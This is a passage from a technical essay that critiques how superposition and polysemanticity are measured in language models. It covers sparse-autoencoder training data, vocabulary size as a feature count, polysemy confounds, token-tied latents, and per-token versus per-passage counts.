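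Other measures would be biased in the opposite direction. In the code model, the merged latent responds to 12 features instead of 4, so a polysemanticity score would be higher for the model with the lower F. A real SAE would not merge features this neatly. If the sparsity limit is soft, as in a ReLU SAE, unfamiliar text can also activate more latents, which could raise F. Unfamiliar text did activate more latents in the Qwen experiment.

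One remedy is to train both SAEs on the same text. Each topic then appears equally often for both, which suits a question about how two models represent that text. However, the text still favours the model whose pretraining data it more closely resembles. The two tokenizers may also split the text into different numbers of tokens, so collecting the same number of tokens from each model may cover different amounts of text. This mismatch matters less if both SAEs get more varied activations than they need for reconstruction to plateau.

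The other remedy is to train each SAE on text that resembles its model's pretraining data. In the example, this removes the false difference by giving both models an F of 11.3. But it introduces another bias if one model's data is harder to compress than the other's. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* trained SAEs with 32,000 latents on the same layer of Llama-3.1 8B and evaluated each on the kind of text it was trained on. The SAEs explained 66.7% of the variance on mathematical text, 68.0% on web text and 71.6% on Python code. The gap between mathematics and code is more than twice the gain from doubling the width of the web-text SAE to 64,000 latents. Two models measured on their own distributions could therefore differ by this much even if they represented every text in the same way.

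Many developers also don't publish their pretraining data. Text generated by the model itself is a possible substitute, but its coverage depends on how it is sampled, and it can omit much of the vocabulary, as in the Gemma example.

A mixture of both distributions is a reasonable compromise for the main comparison, as long as the dictionaries are wide enough to cover both. In a narrow dictionary, text that the model represents poorly would take up latents that could have covered other text. Fine-tuning an existing web-text SAE on the mixture may not remove its bias toward web text. In an experiment on Gemma 2B, fine-tuning a general SAE on textbooks improved downstream loss on the textbooks' subjects, but the latents hardly changed. A researcher could therefore see better reconstruction and assume the bias was gone, even though F still came from almost the same latents.

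A more informative check is to train SAEs for both models on both texts, as in the Qwen experiment, and measure F for all four on the same evaluation text. If the same model scores higher with both training texts, the choice between those texts did not create the ranking. If the order changes, F alone isn't enough to tell which model uses more superposition. The check doubles the number of SAEs, but training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations can keep storage manageable. For Llama-3.1 8B, 40 million activations take up about 330 gigabytes, while 1.28 billion take up over 10 terabytes.

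## Vocabulary size as a feature count in four model families

A researcher can also count features without training a dictionary, by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The number of features is then the vocabulary size V, and each token's row in the language model's output matrix, the last set of weights in the network, gives a direction for that feature. The dot product of a row with the final activation vector is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

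In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used vocabulary size as the feature count for four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They wanted to explain why prediction loss falls as a power law with model size. In their toy model, the loss is inversely proportional to the width m under strong superposition, where the network represents every feature and their directions overlap. They looked for the same pattern in the language models.

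### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues divided each row of the output matrix by its length, which leaves V directions of length 1. They then averaged the squared cosine similarity over pairs of rows, squaring it so that positive and negative overlaps could not cancel. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m across the models. Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to the values, which were "quite noisy". The rows also had non-zero lengths before normalisation, which they took as a sign of strong superposition.

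They measured the loss on four datasets, using each model's own tokenizer, and fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀

with one C and one α for all models and a separate offset L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

The paper presents tokens as features only "as a simple mapping", and Liu and colleagues call the mapping naive in their conference slides. The mapping provides a known number of features, with a direction and a frequency for each, which a comparison with the toy model requires. The frequencies matter because a steep enough distribution changes the toy model's loss exponent to 2(a − 1), where a is the exponent at which frequency falls with rank. Shi and colleagues report that the measured a for tokens was near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss of 1/m.

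A language model's training loss is also defined on tokens, although it is a cross-entropy and the toy model's loss is a squared error. An appendix to the paper argues that overlap should affect both losses similarly. In a simplified version of the argument, the activation vector points exactly along the row of the correct token and gives it a score of s. A token whose row has a cosine similarity of c with that row gets a score of sc, which contributes e^(sc) to the softmax, or about 1 + sc + s²c²/2 for small sc. If the overlaps average zero, so does the middle term, and the last term averages s²/(2m). The wrong tokens therefore get slightly too much probability, and at a fixed s this excess falls as 1/m.

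### The smallest possible overlap

Geometry alone sets a minimum for the mean squared overlap. Let G be the V × V table of dot products between all pairs of normalised rows. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each row has length 1, so the diagonal entries of G are all 1 and its eigenvalues add up to V.
2. The rows lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to V/m, which gives V²/m.
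3. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the V ones on the diagonal leaves at least V²/m − V, or V(V − m)/m, for the overlaps between different tokens.
4. Dividing by the V(V − 1) ordered pairs gives the minimum mean squared overlap:

(V − m) / (m(V − 1))

Liu and colleagues use a related bound on the largest overlap, which is at least the square root of this value.

The paper doesn't list the vocabulary sizes, but GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and many Qwen models have output matrices with 151,936 rows. The table applies the formula to both sizes:

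| Layer width m | Vocabulary V | Tokens per dimension | Minimum mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 50,257 | 65 | 0.00128 |
| 768 | 151,936 | 198 | 0.00130 |
| 2,048 | 151,936 | 74 | 0.00048 |

At a width of 768, tripling the vocabulary triples the number of tokens per dimension but raises the minimum overlap by only 1%. This minimum is 1/m multiplied by 1 − (m − 1)/(V − 1), where m is the width and V is the vocabulary size. The second factor is close to 1 whenever V is much larger than m. Vocabulary size matters more in very wide models. At a width of 8,192, the minimum is about 13% higher for the larger vocabulary than for the smaller one.

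The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. The layer in the third row has more tokens per dimension than the one in the first, but its minimum overlap is less than half as large. A researcher could therefore report more or less superposition in the wider model, depending on the measure.

Developers set both the vocabulary size and the number of dimensions before training, so tokens per dimension doesn't really measure the trained model. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, the ratio of features to dimensions only counts candidate directions. The packing degree requires that those features can be read back, which the ratio does not show.

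### What a 1/m trend can show

Mean squared overlap is computed from trained weights, but random directions would give almost the same value. Their average squared overlap is exactly 1/m, and *Emergent phases of superposition* notes that the minimum approaches this value when features far outnumber dimensions. For GPT-2's vocabulary at a width of 768, the lowest possible value is only 1.5% below the random average, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. An untrained output matrix filled with random numbers would also have non-zero rows and an overlap of about 1/m, so it would pass both tests that Liu and colleagues applied to the weights.

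The trend still shows how the rows use the available space. If the rows of every model occupied only 100 dimensions, their mean squared overlap would stay near 1/100 or above, however wide the model was. A value near 1/m means that the rows spread over most of the dimensions. The inverse of the mean squared overlap is approximately an effective number of dimensions, so the measure describes how evenly the output matrix uses its width and depends little on the number of features.

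If the matrix for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has the minimum overlap, a matrix containing three copies of each row has 150,771 rows and also reaches the minimum for its size. But the three copies always give equal scores, so the model cannot distinguish their tokens. Measuring the largest overlap between any two rows would reveal this problem, because it would be 1, whereas the minimum for that measure is about 0.036.

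Token directions can overlap in a layer without superposition. Suppose a layer has 768 perpendicular features, one per dimension, and each of its 50,257 token rows combines all of them with equal strength and random signs. The mean squared overlap between rows is again about 1/768. The tokens overlap because they share features, as "dog" and "dogs" might share a feature for dogs, but the features themselves do not overlap. Concluding that the layer is in superposition requires assuming that the tokens are its features, which the 1/m trend can't be used to test.

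The measure can also differ between models that make identical predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of a separate output matrix shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. For random rows of length 1 in 768 dimensions, adding a shared vector of length 0.3 raises the mean squared overlap about sixfold, from 0.0013 to about 0.008. Subtracting the average row from all rows before normalising them removes the effect of the shared vector.

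### Rare and unused tokens

Counting features by V gives very common and very rare tokens the same weight. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the rarer half of GPT-2's vocabulary makes up about 6% of the text, and the rarest token occurs about once in 570,000 tokens. In a vocabulary of 151,936 with the same distribution, the rarest token occurs about once in 1.9 million. Developers also often pad the output matrix with rows that belong to no token, so some rows may have no training examples.

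In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition*, rare features are the last to get a direction as the width grows. Features that the network drops have vectors of almost zero length. The paper therefore counts represented features from the lengths sᵢ of their vectors:

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

If all V vectors have the same length, r equals V. If 10,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 rows had a length of 0.3 and the rest had a length of 1, r would be about 42,000, or 55 per dimension instead of 65. Normalising the rows before measuring overlap removes this difference, so short rows count as much as long ones.

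However, a row in a language model can be long even if the model hasn't learned the token. Rows start with random values, and training changes even the rows of tokens that never occur. Each time the model assigns such a token some probability, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the current activation vector from its row. If the activation vectors have a non-zero average, the rows of all unused tokens drift in the same direction. These rows can then overlap strongly, although the model has learned only to avoid predicting their tokens.

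Rare tokens with similar embedding rows can affect mean squared overlap far more than vocabulary size does. If 5% of tokens had rows with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs were random, the mean squared overlap at width m = 768 would be about 48% above 1/m. If only 1% of tokens were in such a group, the increase would be about 2%. Two models could therefore differ in overlap because one tokenizer's vocabulary fits the pretraining text less well. Where each model's pretraining text is available, excluding tokens below a minimum frequency in that text would show how much of the difference comes from rare tokens.

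### Shared input and output matrices

The first layer of a language model also has a vector for each token, called its input embedding. Some developers use a single matrix for both input and output, which saves parameters. GPT-2 and OPT share the matrix, while Pythia has separate ones. In the Qwen2.5 series, only the smaller models share it.

Sharing can affect the overlaps because the same row then has to do two different things. As an input, it has to give later layers information about a token that has just occurred, and as an output, it has to produce a high score when that token is likely to come next. Sharing could therefore cause a gap between GPT-2 and Pythia even if the two had the same vocabulary and width. It could also cause a trend across widths in a family like Qwen2.5, where sharing stops above a certain size. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this.

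The network may also store a token along a different direction from its output row. In the toy model, one matrix both stores features and reads them back, so the overlap between two of its directions is also the interference between their features. A language model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another, and Shi and colleagues treat these two sets of directions separately. For example, two features in a plane might be stored along directions 60 degrees apart. If the network reads each one along a direction perpendicular to the other's stored direction, there is no interference, although the two reading directions have a squared overlap of 0.25. When tokens outnumber dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, but the overlap between output rows still does not measure how much there is.

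The output matrix also doesn't cover everything that a model represents. Earlier layers can hold information about the topic, the syntax or the speaker that affects many tokens at once and has no row in the matrix. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had many times more active latents than either vocabulary in the table has tokens, although not every latent is a feature. The number of features at the output could also be smaller than the vocabulary, as in the example where tokens are built from 768 perpendicular features. V is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features.

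### Width, depth and the loss exponent

The loss result does not depend on the geometry of the output matrix, so it could provide independent support for the superposition account. But wider models usually have more layers too. Suppose the loss has one part proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, and another proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If a model family increases width and depth in proportion, both parts fall as 1/m. A fit on width alone would then give an exponent of 1 even if depth caused most of the improvement.

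In later work, the group separated the effects of width and depth. The conference slides by Liu and colleagues include a fit with an exponent of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fix both exponents at 1 and attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to averaging of errors across layers. In their theory, depth accounts for a third of the loss from limited size when a model has the best shape for its number of parameters. The evidence from Pythia is thin, because Liu and Gore fitted three unknowns to the losses of six models, and they acknowledge that the suite covers a limited range of sizes. They find better support in the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study, which cover a wider range of widths and depths.

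Even a clear 1/m term would not prove that superposition causes it. Liu and Gore describe a competing explanation, which they call the mainstream view, that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data. On this view, models learn common patterns first and learn rarer ones as they get larger. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

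If the superposition account is right, the exponent is also of little use for ranking models. Liu and Gore expect it to be the same for all current language models, whatever their data and architecture, and only coefficients such as C to differ. Their fitted coefficients differ between families, but only modestly given the large uncertainties.

The tokenizer also affects those coefficients. If one tokenizer splits a text into 1,300 tokens and another into 1,200, two models that predict the whole text equally well have per-token losses that differ by about 8%. This difference applies to both C/m and L₀. The 16 offsets in the fit by Liu and colleagues can absorb the change in L₀, but all four families share a single C. Fitting C separately for each family could therefore show differences in C that come only from the tokenizers.

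## Word form counted as polysemanticity

A neuron that responds only to the word "bank" can look polysemantic, because it fires for two unrelated meanings, one in sentences about loans and the other in sentences about rivers. A word with several senses is polysemous, which is a property of the language, not the network. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa try to separate polysemy from polysemanticity in the network.

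### Separating the word from its meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa compare pairs of sentences, each containing a target word. The two targets can share their word, their meaning, both or neither:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | SL: "bank" as a lender, twice | PS: "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | SYN: a word and its synonym | CL: two unrelated words |

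For each sentence, they record the activations of the MLP neurons at the target's last subword, meaning the last of the tokens that make up the word. They measure overlap within a pair in three ways:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of the two activation vectors.
- **Jaccard overlap** is the number of neurons active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. A neuron counts as active if its absolute activation is above the median for that sentence.
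- **Magnitude divergence** is the average difference in activation among the neurons active in both sentences, so a higher value means less overlap.

The median rule makes half the neurons active in every sentence, so two random sets of active neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 1/3. Only the differences between conditions are informative, and the lexical contribution ratio is built on those:

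R_lex = (PS − SYN) / (SL − CL)

where each label stands for the average overlap in that condition. The ratio is positive when a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning.

It is easy to mistake R_lex for the share of the overlap that comes from word form. Suppose a shared word adds w to the overlap of unrelated pairs, a shared meaning adds s, and sharing both adds w + s. Then

R_lex = (w − s) / (w + s)

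An R_lex of 0.5 means that a shared word adds three times as much overlap as a shared meaning, or 75% of the total. An R_lex of 0 means that they add equal amounts.

### Results in nine models

The sentences come from SemCor, a corpus of 1960s English with hand-labelled word senses. Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), with about ten sentences for each of two clearly different senses. Only 251 of the 407 words had a synonym that occurred often enough in the corpus. The nine models ranged in size from BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters each, to LLaMA-2-70B.

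In every model, pairs that shared only a word overlapped more than pairs that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning. In GPT-2, a shared word added over six times as much overlap as a shared meaning in the first layer but less than twice as much in the last, as R_lex fell from 0.74 to 0.29. The result also held on Wikipedia sentences for the three models tested on them.

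The comparison somewhat favours word form, because two uses of "bank" share the word completely, while two synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. It also assumes that the two effects are additive, which is less certain in some models than in others. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model and call it small, but the range from CL to SL in LLaMA-2-70B is only about 0.09. Neither problem makes it likely that the overlap from shared words is an artefact.

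The evidence is less clear for the paper's claim that the network amplifies the effect. R_lex was already between 0.71 and 0.89 when calculated from the input embeddings alone. In the models that read from left to right, it rose slightly at the first MLP layer, for example from 0.713 to 0.735 in GPT-2. By GPT-2's second layer, it had fallen to 0.63. These figures fit a simpler account, in which the network receives the word's identity as input and gradually adds information about its sense.

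A polysemanticity score therefore depends on how far this process has gone by the layer being studied. Halfway through the network, R_lex was 0.25 in ELECTRA, 0.37 in BERT, 0.42 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in LLaMA-2-13B. Part of this gap may arise because BERT and ELECTRA use the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-2 and LLaMA use only the text before it. In "the bank of the river", GPT-2 processes "bank" before "river", so the text available at that position doesn't determine which sense applies. Its neurons would respond alike to both senses there, however many dimensions the model had.

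### Latents that fire for both senses

SAEs show a similar pattern. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a latent as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both senses and the difference between its average activations was less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 32% of active latents in GPT-2 SAEs were sense-blind, as were 19% to 36% in SAEs for Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 dictionary four times as wide gave similar percentages:

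| GPT-2 layer | Sense-blind, 32,000 latents | Sense-blind, 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit from wider dictionaries. They checked whether a GPT-2 SAE's most active latent changed when, and only when, a word's sense changed. Accuracy rose with dictionary width up to about 64 latents per dimension and then levelled off. The two dictionaries in the table have about 43 and 171 latents per dimension, so most of the difference in their widths falls in the range where extra width no longer helped.

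The type of SAE mattered too. ReLU SAEs did best in Minegishi and colleagues' test, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

The percentages in the table are also imprecise. With ten sentences per sense, the measured difference has a standard error of nearly half a standard deviation. A latent whose true difference is 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, would count as sense-blind about a quarter of the time.

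A sense-blind latent, which fires similarly for different senses of a word, does not necessarily respond to the word's form. The paper's main example is a latent at layer 8 of GPT-2 that fires similarly for both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form. But it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot identify any particular word. A latent for nouns, or one that fires on nearly everything, would pass the same test. Checking whether each latent fires less for other words would show how many sense-blind latents are specific to a word.

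The paper's estimate for neurons has a similar problem. Of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa don't explain how they drew these pairs, but about 60% of the pairs in their design share a word. If they used those pairs, 57% is no higher than the rate expected by chance.

### The proposed correction

To correct a polysemanticity score, Ait Hou and Hwa first look for form detectors. For each word, these are the 50 neurons that respond most consistently across its sentences and most differently from their response to other words. The correction lowers the scores of these neurons:

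adjusted score = raw score − R_lex × (average raw score in the layer)

In a layer with an average score of 0.5 and an R_lex of 0.4, the correction would lower a form detector's score by 0.2 and leave every other neuron's score unchanged. In GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic at layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. Of the reclassified neurons, 93% to 94% responded similarly to both senses.

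The correction only works on text annotated with word senses, such as SemCor, because computing R_lex requires knowing which sentences share a meaning. The size of the subtraction is also hard to justify. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as the expected inflation from word form, but R_lex measures how far the effect of word form exceeds that of meaning. When R_lex is 0.4, word form accounts for 70% of the overlap above the level of unrelated pairs. When R_lex is zero, word form still accounts for half of that overlap, but the correction would subtract nothing.

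The correction can add its own error to a comparison of two models. It subtracts more where R_lex is higher, so anything that distorts R_lex in one model also distorts that model's adjusted scores.

The paper's other method removes directions from the activations. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word, then found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 of these directions lowered R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B, and removing 50 made it negative. But 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 erases most of what distinguishes these words from their synonyms. That alone would close the gap, and the paper reports no test on other words.

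The published figures also conflict. The paper reports that removing 20 directions in GPT-2 raised the overlap between senses by 0.019 and lowered the overlap between synonyms by 0.054. Those changes would widen the gap between the two from 0.119 to 0.192, but the paper gives the new gap as 0.047, which fits only if both signs are reversed.

A version without sense labels used each word's nearest neighbours in GPT-2's embedding layer instead of synonyms. The resulting directions overlapped with the labelled ones by 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random directions, so this version recovered only part of the labelled directions.

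### Words that take several tokens

Reading activations at the last subword makes the result depend on the tokenizer. If a word is one token, the input embedding already identifies it. If the tokenizer splits the word into three, the embedding at the last position identifies only the final piece, and the network must get the rest from earlier positions.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how long this takes. They took words that a tokenizer keeps whole, split them artificially and compared the activations at the last piece with those for the intact word. Some splits worked much better than others. Llama-2-7B largely recovered "poor" from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". To find where the word forms, they copied the last piece's activation from a successful split into a failed one, one layer at a time. The table shows the first layer,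 counting from zero, at which this closed at least 80% of the gap between the two:

| Model | Layers in the model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

If a word is one token in one model and three in another, its representation can therefore be complete in the first model and still forming in the second at the same layer. This can also happen with a shared tokenizer if the models have different depths. A quarter of the way through each model, at layer 4 of Pythia-1B and layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B, a three-token word has not reached the threshold in the smaller model but passed it several layers earlier in the larger one.

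A model may never combine the tokens of some split words into a representation of the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) inserted the activation from a split word's last token into a prompt that asked Llama-2-7B to repeat the word. For 22.6% of the words that the model's tokenizer splits, no layer's activation led the model to produce the right word.

Ait Hou and Hwa don't report how many tokens their words take in each model, so we can only infer the effect on their results. Splitting words into several tokens probably raises R_lex. In same-word pairs, the tokenizer usually splits the word the same way in both sentences. In different-word pairs, one word may be whole and the other split, which could make their activations less alike. If PS − SYN is 0.08 and SL − CL is 0.20, for example, R_lex is 0.40. If mismatched splits then lower the overlap of both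 kinds of different-word pair by 0.05, the differences become 0.13 and 0.25, and R_lex rises to 0.52. A model whose tokenizer splits more words would therefore appear more sensitive to word form.

Results from BERT give this some support. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compared pairs of different words in which BERT's tokenizer split neither word, one or both. The three groups had the same distribution of reference similarities, but cosine similarity tended to be lowest when one word was split and was clearly highest when both were. However, the study averaged the activations of all of a word's pieces instead of using only the last one. It also found the pattern in CharacterBERT, which does not split words, so part of the pattern must come from something other than splitting, such as the rarity of the words that BERT splits.

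The effect on the published averages may be small, since the 407 words are fairly common and average about six letters. It could be much larger for technical terms or for languages that a tokenizer splits heavily. Ait Hou and Hwa found that word length was unrelated to the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs, but that gap is measured between uses of the same word, so it would miss a mismatch between different words.

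A direct test could use Busigin and Pinter's method. A researcher would select SemCor words that are single tokens in every model, calculate R_lex at every layer, then split the words into two and three pieces and recalculate it. Splitting both words of each synonym pair, and then only one, would separate the delay from the mismatch. If the curve only shifted by a few layers, comparing the models at later layers would mostly solve the problem. If splitting one word raised R_lex at every layer, the researcher would have to limit the comparison to words that every tokenizer keeps whole. Minegishi and colleagues applied that restriction for GPT-2. The results for good and bad splits should stay separate, because a failed split such as "err" and "or" does not show how a model handles words its tokenizer normally splits.

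### Whether a word is a legitimate feature

One can object that a latent for the word "bank" is not a flaw, because word identity is a property of the input and models use computation to represent it. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished the activations of real words from those of shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy at the last piece, but only 61% at the piece before it, where the word was incomplete. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". On this view, an SAE that learns a latent for a word has succeeded, and that latent is no more polysemantic than one for a frequent token sequence.

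Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons may be useful before the model determines a word's sense. They say only that these neurons are not evidence of superposition, because they encode a word form rather than several compressed concepts. This is right for a neuron that responds to a single word, and the objection supports it. But the objection weakens the paper's claim that SAEs fail to resolve the confound, because a latent for a word is not a problem that SAEs need to resolve.

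The reply is less convincing for the neurons actually identified. Sense-blind neurons predicted word identity with about 85% accuracy, but random neurons and sense-selective ones did about as well. The form detectors also cannot each respond to only one word. Listing fifty neurons for each of 407 words gives 20,350 entries, but an MLP layer in GPT-2 has only 3,072 neurons, so each neuron would appear more than six times on average. Many of the detectors for "bank" must therefore also be detectors for unrelated words. Lowering their polysemanticity scores would hide the neurons that the score is supposed to find, those that respond to several unrelated things.

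## Latents tied to tokens and the unit of counting

Some latents respond to a single token or a short run of tokens, which is even narrower than responding to a word. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied such latents in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small.

They trace these latents to repetition in the training data. At the first token of a text, GPT-2 has no earlier text to use, so the number of distinct activation vectors is at most the vocabulary size, and common tokens produce the same vector repeatedly. Later positions allow far more combinations, but some short sequences are still extremely common, and many in OpenWebText occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The last three tokens are also usually enough to approximately determine GPT-2's activation vector. As with other frequent features, an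 SAE gains most by reconstructing these sequences well.

The measurements fit this explanation. The SAE had lower error on more common tokens and activated fewer latents for them. L0 therefore depends partly on how common the tokens in the evaluation text are, at least for SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents.

Dooms and Wilhelm also ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model on its own and recorded which latents fired. At layer 8, 76% of latents responded to at least one isolated token. They used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent. For 39% of the responding latents, the prediction matched the top activation, and for 66% it matched at least one. They estimate that 35% to 45% of RES-JB latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some latents doing both. They also inspected the first 21 latents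 at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to one token, such as "told" or "example", and four responded to a small group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

Latents in newer models can also depend on tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few tokens associated with these latents into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. The latents are not a random sample, so the percentages don't apply to whole dictionaries. The paper also gives a reason for this dependence that is unrelated to frequency. If reasoning always comes with the same cue word but otherwise varies along many directions, a sparsity penalty preserves the cue and suppresses most of the variation.

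### How the tokenizer allocates latents

According to Dooms and Wilhelm, the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common ones share a latent with similar tokens. In wider dictionaries, each latent responds to fewer tokens. The tokenizer determines which strings are tokens and how often each one occurs, so it influences what the latents represent.

For example, one tokenizer might keep "government" whole while another splits it into "govern" and "ment". A latent for this word would be a single-token latent in the first model and a two-token latent in the second. The second model's dictionary may also have a latent for "ment", which is also the ending of "payment" and "treatment". That dictionary would then have more latents for the same words, but a smaller share of its whole-word latents would count as single-token.

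This complicates the comparison in which single-token latents were 46 times rarer in LlamaScope than in GemmaScope. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 3.1's. That difference is unlikely to explain the 46-fold gap by itself, but it is another confound besides those from the SAEs.

### A lookup table for the token

To free latents from reconstructing tokens, Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table to the SAE, with one learned vector W(t) for each token t in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

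Dz + c + W(t)

where t is the current token. The encoder still receives the full activation vector, but the latents only have to reconstruct what the table leaves out. Each entry starts from the activation vector that the model produces for that token without any context, and training then adjusts it.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. L0 might therefore be 45 instead of 60 for the same model and error. Fewer than 5% of the latents responded to any single token. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76% for RES-JB, which came from differently trained SAEs and possibly a different activation threshold. The tokenized SAE's latents were also much less similar to single-token activations than those of an identically trained TopK SAE.

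The table also helped in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the language model's prediction loss by the following percentages:

| Layer | TopK SAE | Tokenized TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

These SAEs were undertrained, on only 70 million tokens. A mistake kept one of the tokenized SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison from learning its table. The table of 50,257 token vectors for GPT-2 also roughly triples the parameters of a dictionary with 12,288 latents, so part of the improvement may come from size. The evidence that the remaining latents represent more complex properties is preliminary, since Dooms and Wilhelm scored only 20 latents per SAE by hand.

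Counts still depend on the tokenizer when the table is used. In the "government" example, the table can represent the whole word in the first model but only "ment" in the second, where a latent still has to represent the word. The table would therefore remove more latents from the model whose tokenizer keeps more words whole. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to sequences of several tokens. A table indexed by whole words could treat both tokenizers alike when comparing models.

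### Counts per token, per byte and per passage

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, but tokens cover different amounts of text in different models. Suppose two models both have an L0 of 60, and their tokenizers average 4.5 and 3.5 bytes per token. (A byte is one character in plain English text.) The first model then has 60/4.5, or 13.3, activations per byte and the second has 17.1, which is 29% more.

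Dividing by bytes corrects for the amount of text, but not for latents that stay active over several tokens. A latent for a passage's topic might fire on every token, so splitting the same passage into more tokens adds activations without adding information. A latent that fires only at the end of a word fires once per word under either tokenizer. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly distinguishes high-level properties, which it assumes stay constant over a sequence, from properties of the specific token.

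Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B to measure how long the signal along a latent's direction lasts after the latent fires. The signal stayed above its average level over later tokens and faded at very different rates for different latents. It faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, so part of the persistence comes from the document's context. The latent itself can stop firing while the signal lingers, because the signal can fall below the activation threshold.

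Luo and colleagues trained SAEs in which each latent learns how much of its previous value to carry forward. Most latents learned to fade quickly, but a few learned to persist for a long time, so no single correction factor can convert per-token counts for all latents.

To see how much the unit of counting can matter, suppose two models represent the same features of a 105-word, 630-byte passage. Each model has 20 topic latents that fire on every token and 600 word latents. Every word activates 40 word latents at its last token, and each word latent fires seven times in total. All activations have a value of 1.

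| | 4.5 bytes per token | 3.5 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 140 | 180 |
| Total activations | 7,000 | 7,800 |
| Activations per token (L0) | 50 | 43.3 |
| Activations per byte | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Effective feature count F | 302 | 249 |
| Distinct latents in the passage | 620 | 620 |

The first model scores 15% higher per token, while the second scores 11% higher per byte. F is also higher for the first model, because the 20 topic latents account for a larger share of the second model's activation. Dividing F by bytes would not help, since F does not grow in proportion to text length.

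Only the last row gives the correct result, that the models are equal. The number of distinct latents per passage is the number of latents that fire at least once in a fixed stretch of text, averaged over many such stretches. Formally, for a passage x and a threshold θ,

N(x) = number of latents i for which the maximum of zᵢ over all tokens in x is greater than θ

F can use the same unit if a researcher calculates the shares from each latent's maximum activation in each passage. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also takes the maximum over each text, partly to make the result less sensitive to length and repetition.

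Both models have to be given the same passages, with length set in bytes or words, because the number of distinct latents increases with length, but usually not in proportion. The threshold also matters, since more tokens give each latent more chances to fire by mistake. If each of 32,768 latents fired wrongly on one token in 10,000, about 455 latents would do so at least once in 140 tokens and about 585 in 180 tokens. This could create a false difference of 130 latents in the example. Latents for fragments such as "ment" would still count, even if they are unnecessary in the other model.
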